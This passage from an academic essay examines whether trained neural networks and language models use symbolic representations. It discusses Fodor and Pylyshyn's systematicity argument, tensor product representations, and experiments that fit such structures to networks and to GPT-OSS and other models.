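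They defend the fourth premise by distinguishing a unit from its label. A network may have a unit labelled "A&B" that excites a unit labelled "A". Although the first label contains the second, the first unit doesn't contain the second unit. The network would run the same way with any other labels, just as the zebra classifier did after "stripes" became "dax". Giving each role its own features, such as John-subject, loves and Mary-object, doesn't help, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Richer features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", distinguish the two sentences, but then the network needs about as many features as there are sentences. These features would have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels, so finding one in a network would be no reason to expect another.

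This conclusion still allows a network to implement a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, connectionists therefore face a dilemma. Their models either merely associate unstructured representations, which can't account for much of cognition, or process structured ones and so only show how a symbolic mind is implemented. The second option disappoints connectionists who want a new theory of the mind, but it would help someone trying to explain a particular network, because the explanation could describe the symbols and ignore the machinery underneath. Premise 3 of the argument about concept-based explanations would then be false of that network.

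The argument also can't be applied unchanged to trained networks, because its first premise is about people. Whether a language model is systematic has to be tested, and the tests vary in difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes three grades of systematicity that the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished. The weakest requires a network to handle new sequences of words correctly. Strong systematicity requires it to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in training. Strong semantic systematicity requires it to get the meaning right as well as the grammar. A network that has seen both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" may have memorised them separately, so success on both is no evidence that their representations share parts.

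### The binding problem and tensor products

Adding up word vectors gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". If cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), both sentences sum to (1, 1), leaving out the verb they share. Keeping track of which element goes with which position is called the binding problem.

Paul Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, uses vectors for the positions too. The elements are called fillers and the positions are called roles. In this example, subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role and arranging the results in a matrix, with one row per number in the filler and one column per number in the role. The sum of the matrices for all the pairs represents the sentence. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

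| Sentence | Subject bound to its role | Object bound to its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | [0 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The sums differ, and multiplying either one by the subject vector recovers the subject. The first gives (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), the vector for cats. The second gives (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

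In general, if the fillers are f₁, f₂, … and their roles are r₁, r₂, …, the matrix is M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …. Multiplying it by a role r gives f₁(r₁·r) + f₂(r₂·r) + …, where r₁·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. If the roles have length 1 and are at right angles, only the filler for r remains. If the roles overlap, other fillers interfere with the result. With object = (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by the subject vector gives cats + 0.6 × dogs, or (1, 0.6). Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly cats, because the dot product of that vector is 1 with subject and 0 with object. Such a vector exists for each role as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

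This works the same way whichever animals the sentence mentions. If horses have a vector, the same multiplication retrieves it. Swapping the two columns turns "x chases y" into "y chases x" for any x and y. If a network works this way, one can deduce how it will represent and transform sentences it has never processed.

The matrix alone doesn't guarantee this. If the next layer only adds the two columns, it gets (1, 1) for both sentences, so the arrangement doesn't affect the output.

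Adding all the bound pairs for Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-clause example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", would mix up the clauses, just as their lists of features did. Binding each clause's whole matrix to a further role, "first clause" or "second clause", keeps the clauses separate. Retrieving John then takes two multiplications, one to get the clause and one to get its subject. But with fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10, a clause takes 1,000 numbers, a pair of clauses takes 10,000, and each further level of nesting multiplies the total by ten.

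### Does a network need explicit constituents?

In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case proves too much. It makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems, so if it worked, it would show that these networks can't have structured representations either, though everyone in the dispute agrees that they can. Chalmers compares it to a proof that life can't arise on any planet, whose defender, when reminded of Earth, replies that the proof covers only the other planets. Unless something in the proof explains why Earth is an exception, it might well have missed other exceptions.

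Chalmers thinks the mistake is in the fourth premise, which generalizes from networks with one unit per concept to all networks. If each concept has a fixed unit, the only way to combine concepts is to activate several units at once, which gives an unstructured sum like (1, 1). Fodor and Pylyshyn correctly add that spreading a concept over many units needn't give it parts, but their conclusion requires that it *can't*. In a tensor product, the units that represent a concept depend on its role. In the table, cats activate the top left cell as subject and the top right cell as object.

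One could rescue the argument by claiming that only systems with Classical constituents can have compositional meaning, and that only Classical systems have such constituents. This version does exempt implementations. Chalmers objects that its first step assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn had to prove. The objection is fair, since tensor products are the kind of case in dispute.

The constituents of a tensor product representation need not be visible in it, even when they can be recovered from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely accepted test by Tim van Gelder: a sentence-like representation is one that can't occur without its constituents also occurring. For example, writing "John loves Mary" involves writing "John". Now suppose the vectors for cats and subject are both (1, 1), and the vectors for dogs and object are both (1, −1). Cats as subject gives [1 1; 1 1], dogs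 as object gives [1 −1; −1 1], and their sum is [2 0; 0 2]. Two of the cells that cats as subject would fill with 1 are now 0, so its pattern isn't visible in the sum the way "cats" is visible in a written sentence. Yet multiplying the sum by the subject vector gives (2, 2), which is twice the vector for cats.

This example affects the argument about concept-based explanations whichever way one defines a symbol. If symbols have to pass van Gelder's test, the network has none, but its general rules for retrieving and swapping fillers still permit deduction, so Premise 2 is false. If it is enough that the parts are exactly recoverable and that the network processes them by role, then this network has symbols, and Premise 3 depends on whether training ever produces networks like it. (Researchers have looked for them by fitting tensor products to trained networks.)

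*Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that the original argument fails but maintains that its conclusion survives the alleged counterexamples, including those of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Chalmers used experiments in which networks operated directly on the structure in distributed patterns to answer the suspicion that the patterns merely store it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a network can be trained to recognise "John loves Mary" without "Mary loves John", so any systematicity it has is an accident. But several philosophers pointed out that a programmer can also write symbolic rules that cover only one of the sentences, so neither kind of architecture guarantees systematicity by itself. An explanation of one trained network does not need such a guarantee, because it depends on whether that network has a general operation now.

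### When the parts vary with context

Smolensky's own position was not simply that networks contain symbols in disguise. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes the activities of single units as "subsymbols", fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. Many of them together correspond to one symbol, and the network works on them numerically, without rules for symbols. From a distance, behaviour can look as if it follows hard rules, while the network is really balancing many soft numerical constraints, so it will sometimes depart from the rules. (Smolensky compares this to explanation in physics.)

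Rules that describe a network approximately can still support exact predictions. Suppose the subject is "cats", represented exactly as (1, 0), but the network retrieves it as (0.9, 0.2) and then outputs the animal with the larger number. The output is still "cats". As long as each number is off by less than 0.5, the rule "output the subject" is exactly right. This limit is part of the explanation's domain of validity, and someone has to establish that the errors stay within it.

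A harder problem arises if the parts change with context. Smolensky expected that subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would give a quite different vector for coffee than using a tree or a man instead of the can. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this would ruin inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. They add that similar meanings aren't enough unless someone specifies a similarity that preserves the inference.

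An inference can sometimes hold even if a word's meaning shifts between premises, provided the shift is bounded. Suppose "slower" refers to top speed in one sentence and to average speed over a minute in the other, and the two speeds never differ by more than 20 kilometres an hour for any of the three. The conclusion then follows whenever the Ferrari is more than 20 kilometres an hour faster than the rabbit. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that similarity without a stated bound doesn't justify an inference, but strict sameness isn't required when there is a bound. People usually estimate concept directions by averaging over many contexts, which doesn't provide such a bound because the average doesn't show how far the direction shifts from one context to another.

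### Explicit rules, tacit knowledge and conformity

A network can also have a rule in more than one sense. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding uses distinctions that the philosopher Martin Davies drew in 1990. Imagine three systems that all answer "Paris" to five differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is:

- The first looks up a stored entry that gives the tower's location. It has explicit knowledge.
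- The second has no such entry, but a single internal mechanism takes it from each of the five questions to the answer. It has tacit knowledge.
- The third has memorised five separate pairs of question and answer. It merely conforms to the rule.

The system that memorised five question-answer pairs and the one that uses a shared mechanism give the same five answers, but interventions can distinguish them. Changing the shared mechanism changes all five answers, while changing one memorised pair changes only one. The memorised pairs don't imply an answer to a sixth question about the tower, but someone who knows that a shared mechanism responds to every question mentioning the tower can deduce the answer.

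Tacit knowledge is therefore enough for deduction, without any stored rule. This is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because a Classical machine needn't store its rules either and can have its program wired in. But the data it transforms, such as the structure of the sentence it is parsing, must be explicit. So failing to find stored rules in a network is not evidence for Premise 3.

Davies, however, doubted that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, for a reason close to Smolensky's point about coffee. One mechanism can handle every input of a kind only if those inputs share a property that triggers it. If "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns for coffee, they may trigger different mechanisms. Budding thinks this requirement is too strict. Language models map similar words and phrases to nearby vectors, and being nearby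 may be enough for the same mechanism to handle them.

Similar inputs may be processed in the same way, but they need not be. For example, a unit that is active only when its input exceeds 1 responds to 1.01 but not to 0.99. Budding also cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered a language model's weights to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. In Budding's account, after the location was changed to Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Its responses to differently worded prompts changed together, which a shared mechanism would produce and separately memorised pairs would not. This is good evidence of a common cause for the prompts tested, though Budding calls it preliminary and acknowledges that identical processing is hard to confirm.

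### The strong feature hypothesis

Many attempts to explain language models depend on the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that everything the network represents is a direction in activation space, with the claim that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If this were true, a large enough list of features would describe the whole computation, and one could check a model for dangerous features by going through the list. Few researchers may hold this view explicitly, but a plan to make models safe by listing all their features depends on something like it.

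The evidence for particular concept directions doesn't establish this, and there are several reasons to doubt it. One is that a longer list of concepts can be a worse explanation. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions, all of length 1 and at right angles. Six dictionary entries are enough to describe this, but a sparse autoencoder with room for nine could learn one for each combination, such as "red square". Its training objective would favour the nine, because it penalises the total size of the coefficients. Using separate colour and shape entries takes two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2, whereas a single entry of length 1 in the combined direction needs a coefficient of only √2, or about 1.41. The nine entries reconstruct the data perfectly, but they don't show that the network reuses colours and shapes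 across combinations. Someone who has only that list therefore has no basis for predicting how the network would treat a red hexagon.

Some states may also have a function without having a meaning recognisable from the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't represent anything in the picture or text the program is processing. If a network contains a similar state, looking at the inputs that activate it most will not reveal its function, because one would first have to understand the procedure that uses it.

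A label can be correct and still not explain what a feature responds to. A feature that is active on Arabic text may respond to the alphabet or to the grammar. These two possibilities lead to opposite predictions for Persian, which uses a version of the same alphabet, and for Arabic written in Latin letters.

The deepest doubt is whether the network has to represent everything it uses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". A chess player who pictures the board still has to find a move on the pictured board, which is much the same problem. If every step required consulting another representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must be disposed to act in the right way without consulting one. Suppose a program such as AlphaZero prefers one move to another because it has searched many continuations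 and the first move led to better positions on average. The program's final scores may represent the preference explicitly, but there may be no state that represents the reason for it.

A partial list of concept directions may still be enough to find one example of a worrying representation. It is much riskier to infer that a model can't do something because no feature for it is on the list, since the ability may be tacit. That possibility undermines the strong feature hypothesis but does not support Premise 3, because a network can use symbols for some purposes and unlisted dispositions for others.

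### Several formats in one network

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that there may be no single answer to how a network represents things. Natural languages have words that refer to objects and whole sentences that can be true or false, and the nervous system also seems to use several formats. For transformers, Mallory suggests at least three:

- In a nominal representation, the link to what it represents is arbitrary. Some ways of assigning numbers to word fragments are like this, as the number reveals nothing about the word.
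- In an analogue representation, the structure of the states mirrors a structure in the world, as when similar colours have nearby vectors.
- In a structural representation, a relation between two states stands for a relation between two things.

Any two vectors have some distance between them, but for Mallory that distance represents something only if an operation in the network uses it. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, have such an operation: they compare vectors at different positions by their dot products and use the results to set how much each word affects another. Mallory argues that older recurrent networks, which compress a text into one running vector, have no operation that compares the vectors of separate words. Adding dimensions to a vector therefore doesn't by itself add anything to its format, because the network may have no operation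 that is sensitive to them.

Belonging to one of the three types does not make a representation symbolic in the full sense. A nominal code for "cats", for example, has a discrete part but no arrangement of parts. Still, the argument against a single format applies to symbols too. If a network can use one format for colours and another for the grammar of a sentence, the claim that "the representations of trained networks are not symbolic" is too general to test unless it specifies a network and a task.

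An argument from architecture could make a general answer possible again. Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that human language relies on "supralinear" formats of computation, while transformers support at best linear ones. ("Linear" here describes a format of processing and is unrelated to whether concepts are directions.) If Klein is right, transformers can't process language in the format that people do. But Premise 3 requires that transformers have no symbols of any kind, and that wouldn't follow, since a system might still handle short sentences by binding fillers to a fixed set of roles.

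A representation may be symbolic for one task and not for another, depending on whether the same parts occur in new combinations and whether later layers treat those parts according to their roles. A language model might meet both conditions when it represents the subjects and objects of short sentences, but not when it represents who owns what at the end of a long story. The argument's conclusion could then apply to explanations of how the model represents ownership, if Premises 1 and 2 are true, but it would not apply to explanations of how it represents subjects and objects.

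## Evidence of symbolic structure inside trained networks

Only experiments on particular networks doing particular tasks can therefore test Premise 3, that the representations of trained networks are not symbolic. For a long time the main evidence came from behaviour, in particular from whether networks could handle new combinations of familiar parts as people do.

### Why behaviour does not settle it

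Cognitive scientists used to infer that people think in symbols from the way people combine ideas, say things nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that these abilities no longer show that a system uses symbols, because large neural networks now have all of them to some degree. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares. If networks can do these things without symbols, then the same abilities are poor evidence of symbols in people.

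This account still uses symbols, but at a different level of explanation. Griffiths and colleagues follow David Marr in separating the computational level, which describes the problem a system has to solve and the ideal solution, from the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps the system uses. Arithmetic, grammar and computer code are symbolic systems, so a network trained on them will behave roughly as a symbolic system would. A symbolic description of the problem is correct regardless of what happens inside the network.

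The argument works only if the networks lack symbols, because networks that acquired symbols in training would be no exception to the old inference. Griffiths and colleagues accept that training may have produced symbols, and they ask for research on the mechanisms. Three of the five (McCoy, Pavlick and Webb) have worked on experiments of that kind, so the dispute isn't between two separate groups of researchers.

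One such experiment shows how behaviour can mislead. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. After the example "cup tree tree", which follows the rule ABB, the correct completion of "sun hat" is "hat". After "cup tree cup", which follows ABA, it is "sun". To test whether a model represents the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb took the vector at the example's third word, subtracted the average vector for one rule and added the average for the other. If it does, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives.

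With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, the answer switched almost every time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and only these two rules, it switched 5% of the time, even though the model completed new sequences correctly. Adding eight more rules raised this to 95%, and training the two-rule models for much longer also raised it sharply. So two networks can do equally well on an ordinary test even if this intervention can find a representation of the rule in only one of them.

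### What would count against symbols

Observing a network's behaviour is more informative after changing something inside it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, based a set of tests on this idea and on criteria from Fodor's later work on concepts. In their view, whether a network has symbolic concepts depends on what it does and why, not on whether it stores vectors or explicit symbols. They tested five image networks on simple pictures in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy).

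| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to the right things | Change one property of a picture and see whether the label changes correctly | About 98% correct |
| A concept is the same in every combination | Train a detector for "vertical" on some classes and use it on others | About 75% correct after training on one class per concept, and better after training on many |
| Concepts are separable | Remove the layout information and see whether detectors for shape and stroke still work | They mostly do |
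| Concepts affect the output | Remove the layout information and see whether the system stops telling layouts apart | All five networks fail |

In the last test, the removal disabled the layout detector, but the classifier that named the pictures still told layouts apart far better than chance. Perhaps the networks store each class as a unit alongside its parts, and the classifier relies on the unit. But the method deleted only one direction, and the same information may exist elsewhere in the vector. When Lovering and Pavlick deleted more directions, they damaged all the concepts, including the ones they meant to keep. They conclude that either the representation or the removal method could be at fault.

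The failures on this test have two very different explanations, so they give little support to Premise 3. Passing would also have been weak evidence against the premise, because nothing in these pictures depended on how the parts were arranged. A clean horizontal oval is the same whichever property we list first.

A better test needs a task in which arrangement matters, and a method shown to find symbols in networks known to have them and none in networks known to lack them. With such a method, any of three results would be evidence against symbols: no scheme of parts and positions fits the network's vectors, a scheme fits only the combinations used to fit it, or moving a part to another position inside the vector does not change the output in the corresponding way.

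### Fitting tensor products to small networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for all of these results. Their hypothesis is that ordinary training produces tensor product representations. (Smolensky is one of the authors.) They call their method DISCOVER. One of their examples is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning QMZ into ZMQ. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector E, and its decoder produces the reversed list from E. The method has four steps:

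1. Train the network and record E for each list.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a position to each letter, such as "first" or "second from the end".
3. Give each letter a vector f and each role a vector r, and approximate E by W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Here ⊗ is the multiplication that binds a filler to a role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Adjust all these numbers until the squared error is as small as possible.
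4. For lists that played no part in the fitting, give the decoder the approximation instead of E, and count how often it outputs the whole list correctly.

The formula is not guaranteed to fit well. With left-to-right roles, for example, it implies that the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, equals the vector for VMZ. The terms for "Q first" and "S second" cancel, which leaves V in first place. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would not satisfy equations like this one.

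McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network. With roles that give a letter's position from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. It did nearly as well with roles counted from the right, but badly with roles counted from the left, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. The decoder also did badly with a scheme that ignores order by giving every letter the same role.

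They repeated this with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving, which turns QMZVR into QRMVZ. Two-ended roles averaged 0.973 accuracy in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 0.99 in the others. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles instead of 21, yet it did worse every time, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the good fits. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant. The scheme without positions worked reasonably well on this task, which suggests that it failed on the others because they required networks to represent order.

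### Full stops in seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every word, so it has no obvious single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the full stop would summarize the preceding text. To test this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct that text from the vector alone. They did this for seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The reconstruction was perfect for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was usually more than 85% accurate for lists of nouns and more than 50% accurate for complex sentences, where one wrong word counted as a failure.

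DISCOVER's approximations worked about as well as the real vectors for lists and perfectly for simple sentences. For complex sentences, they worked better than the real vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstruction was correct 71% of the time from the real vectors and 96% of the time from the approximations.

McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence for what they call limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully being them. On this view, the model's vectors imperfectly implement the tensor product that the fitted formula states exactly. That is plausible, but the reconstructing network only had to recover the words in order, so whatever the formula leaves out may be noise for that task and still affect what the language model does.

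Grammatical roles, such as "adjective modifying the object", fitted the representations of full stops less well than positions counted from both ends of the sentence, even when McCoy and colleagues trained the separate network to output a grammatical analysis. These representations apparently encode word order more than grammar. The experiment does not show whether the language models themselves use any of this structure, because a separate network read the representations.

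### Arithmetic, logic, code and language in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks in four domains. They replaced its vectors at all 25 layers, for every part of the input that could vary between prompts, and had it answer using the replacements. Without the replacements, its accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on turning sentences into the passive and above 0.96 on the other tasks. With the best role scheme, accuracy after the replacement stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of those figures. That scheme used task-specific roles and was based on the assumption that each word's vector also carries information about all the words before it.

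Because the formula is a sum, it also allows precise edits. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", one can subtract the term for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the term for "clever" as the object's adjective. If the network treats these terms as symbols, it should respond as though the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, most of them about 100 times, and on average the answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time. Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time in a task that required changing a sentence's tense, while moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time.

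McCoy and colleagues found that editing a word's own vector was almost enough to replace that word with another. When they moved a word to another position, though, success fell substantially unless they also edited the vectors of later words. Looking for a sentence's structure in a single word's vector would therefore miss much of it.

An edit of this sort might only move a word along the line, without affecting the grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

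- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both, moving "popular" so that it describes the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. But the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the other, so the grammatical moves differ. If only word order mattered, the edit made for either sentence would work on the other. For pairs like this in the tense task, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched one never did. But for some sentences with relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, so word order seems to matter somewhat there.

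### Combinations left out of the fitting

Neither the substitutions nor the edits show that the network reuses its parts. It might have one vector for "clever" with the subject and an unrelated vector for "clever" with the object. DISCOVER could learn both from examples, and an edit could subtract one and add the other. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this for substitution by building a network with an independent random vector for each combination of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted it well even though it had no reusable parts, so substitution can be highly accurate in a network without symbols.

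Leaving pairs out of the fitting gives a better test. McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER to lists in which, for example, C never came third, and then tested it on lists in which it did. If every pair has its own unrelated vector, the familiar pairs give no information about the missing one. The best strategy is then to place the letters with familiar vectors and guess the order of the rest. With n unseen pairs, the guess is right with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/6 for three. DISCOVER failed completely on unseen pairs for the network with random vectors but succeeded for a network that McCoy and colleagues had built as a tensor product, so the test can distinguish the two kinds of network.

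Almost all the trained networks passed. DISCOVER did better than guessing for every combination of small network and task except the transformer on the interleaving task. It also did better than guessing for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS and for the full stops of all seven language models, apart from some first layers. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on inputs with two unseen pairs, where guessing would give 0.50. These inputs come from the data that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method.

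| Task | Example | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 0.94 |
| Running code | Add "Q" to the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | 1.00 |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 1.00 |
| Past to present | The polite economists stopped the tourists. | The polite economists stop the tourists. | 1.00 |
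| Statement to question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | 1.00 |

Arithmetic is the clear failure, as one would expect if GPT-OSS had a separate code for each number in each position. Substitution and editing both worked well on the same task, so good results on those tests do not rule out this failure. But the failure could come from the fitting, because DISCOVER had only seven of the ten digits to learn from in each position, compared with dozens of nouns in the language tasks.

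The way DISCOVER is fitted can change the results. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that discourages it from using more dimensions than it needs, since with enough dimensions it can memorise each pair separately. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy on inputs with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The successes remain valid because the penalty can't put reusable parts into a network that lacks them, and McCoy and colleagues chose its strength using different pairs from those in the final test. The failures are harder to interpret, because a better fitting method or an untried role scheme might remove them.

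The unseen pairs were new to DISCOVER, but the networks had been trained on such combinations. This matters because networks often do badly on combinations missing from their training data. Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn well-organised vectors only for the combinations it was trained on. If so, an explanation in terms of fillers and roles could let people deduce how the network represents sentences they have never examined, but only if those sentences resemble some in its training data.

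These results are enough to reject Premise 3 as a claim about all trained networks, if approximately separable parts count as symbols. But the tasks favour symbolic structure, because a short symbolic program could solve each one perfectly, and McCoy and colleagues note that most uses of natural language are not like that. Premise 3 could still be true of the representations a model uses to judge, for example, whether a letter sounds sincere.

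### What the fitted formula leaves out

DISCOVER replaces only the vectors that represent the input, so the network itself still has to compute the output from them.

In the arithmetic task, the fitted formula lets someone deduce roughly what vectors GPT-OSS will have for a new expression, but not what answer it will give. For 7 + −6 × 3, the fitted vector is a sum with a separate term for each symbol. A term can depend on a number's position and on the operators before it, but no term depends on both the 6 and the 3. A product can't be a sum of that kind. If u(x) + v(y) equalled x × y for all numbers, then u(1) + v(1) would equal [u(1) + v(0)] + [u(0) + v(1)] − [u(0) + v(0)] = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, but 1 × 1 is 1. The multiplication must therefore happen in the model's own processing. The edits show that this processing is sensitive to roles, but not what its steps are.

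Someone must also assign the roles before the formula can be applied. McCoy and colleagues chose them from their own knowledge of each task and wrote parsing rules to apply them. One role in the code task is, in effect, "second letter of the first list, which is called y". The parsing rules determine that "clever" belongs to the subject, so the formula doesn't explain how GPT-OSS determines this.

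A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses the chosen roles either. If a network used only left-to-right positions, two-ended roles would still fit it perfectly, because each one includes a left-to-right position. Other proposals for binding with vectors are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network uses. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tensor product fits. But deducing behaviour requires knowing which roles the network uses, because roles based on word order and roles based on grammar lead to different predictions for sentences like those about the popular tutor.

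Still, the researchers' choice did not guarantee success, since several reasonable schemes failed. The scheme with the most roles did not always perform best either. For syllogisms, the best scheme had 1,772 roles and its closest competitor had 1,956. In the other five tasks, the best scheme had more roles than its closest competitor, so the extra roles may account for some of its advantage. An earlier version of DISCOVER, which Soulos and colleagues used in 2020, learned the roles instead of relying on researchers to specify them, but nobody has yet applied it to models and tasks on this scale.

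### Heads that abstract, continue and retrieve

Other researchers have traced the processing itself, on a narrower task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama3-70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third to finish. The words were random, so associations between them could not help, and the model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head, each of which does part of the work:

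- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the third word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of As and Bs in the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills that place in the unfinished example and make it the output.

Yang and colleagues separated the mark from the word by comparing examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". The third word is "cup" in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied the output of individual heads from one run of the model into another and measured how far the answer moved towards the answer the other rule would give. Copying the early heads' output had this effect at the third word of each example, and copying the middle heads' output had it at the end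 of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example.

The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The middle heads were largely different from the induction heads found in earlier research, which detect literal repetition of a word. The scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.13.

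This comes close to the fourth condition for a symbolic representation, that the system processes the whole according to the arrangement of its parts. The fit is approximate because the marks for A and B also carry some information about which word is involved. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The interventions used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, 20 for each selection of heads, so they don't show what goes wrong in the 5% it answered incorrectly.

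Another network may follow the same rule by different steps. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained also had symbol abstraction heads, three of them in the first layer, but no induction or retrieval heads of this kind. Their later layers rotated the vector at the end of the prompt for ABA but not for ABB, so that the right word ended up in the part of the vector that determines the output. Someone who knew only that both models use symbols for A and B could predict their answers, but would wrongly predict the effect of intervening on a late layer in at least one of them.

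Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed likely to help with symbols, such as separate vectors for determining where to attend and what to copy. The rule intervention still worked in all the altered models, at least 90% of the time on average. Similar signs of symbols appeared in plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. The intervention's success depended instead on the variety of the training data. It almost never switched the answer with 200 training examples, and always did with 100,000. These results make it hard to defend Premise 3 by arguing that some architecture can't support symbols, at least for patterns this simple.

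### Counting, and where the symbolic description breaks down

The variables in these patterns have words as their values, but Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for variables whose values are numbers. They trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens followed by a signal, then output the same number of tokens and stop. One simple program for this task adds 1 to a count for each token read, subtracts 1 for each token written, and stops at zero. Another counts the tokens read and written separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

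To test whether a network matches a program, Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of its activation vector that puts the count in certain coordinates. They then replaced those coordinates with the ones from another run. For example, if the count from a run that has read three tokens replaces the count in a run that has read nine, and the signal comes next, the network should output three tokens. The score is the share of swaps after which all later output matches the program's prediction.

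Recurrent networks, which carry a single vector forward from token to token, matched the one-count program well when the tokens they read differed from the token they wrote. When the tokens were the same, neither program matched well, although the networks still did the task with more than 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues wrote another program based on what they saw in these networks, but it scored only 58.1%. A small change in the task was therefore enough to make the symbolic description fit poorly.

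They then allowed any invertible linear map instead of only rotations. For GRUs, a type of recurrent network, the scores rose above 95% for both programs, probably because the single count equals the number of tokens read minus the number written, so a flexible enough map can construct either program's variables from the other's. Some programs still scored lower, so the test could still give a negative result, but it could no longer distinguish these two. DISCOVER also includes a free linear map, which is another reason to give more weight to its results for unseen pairs than to its ordinary fits.

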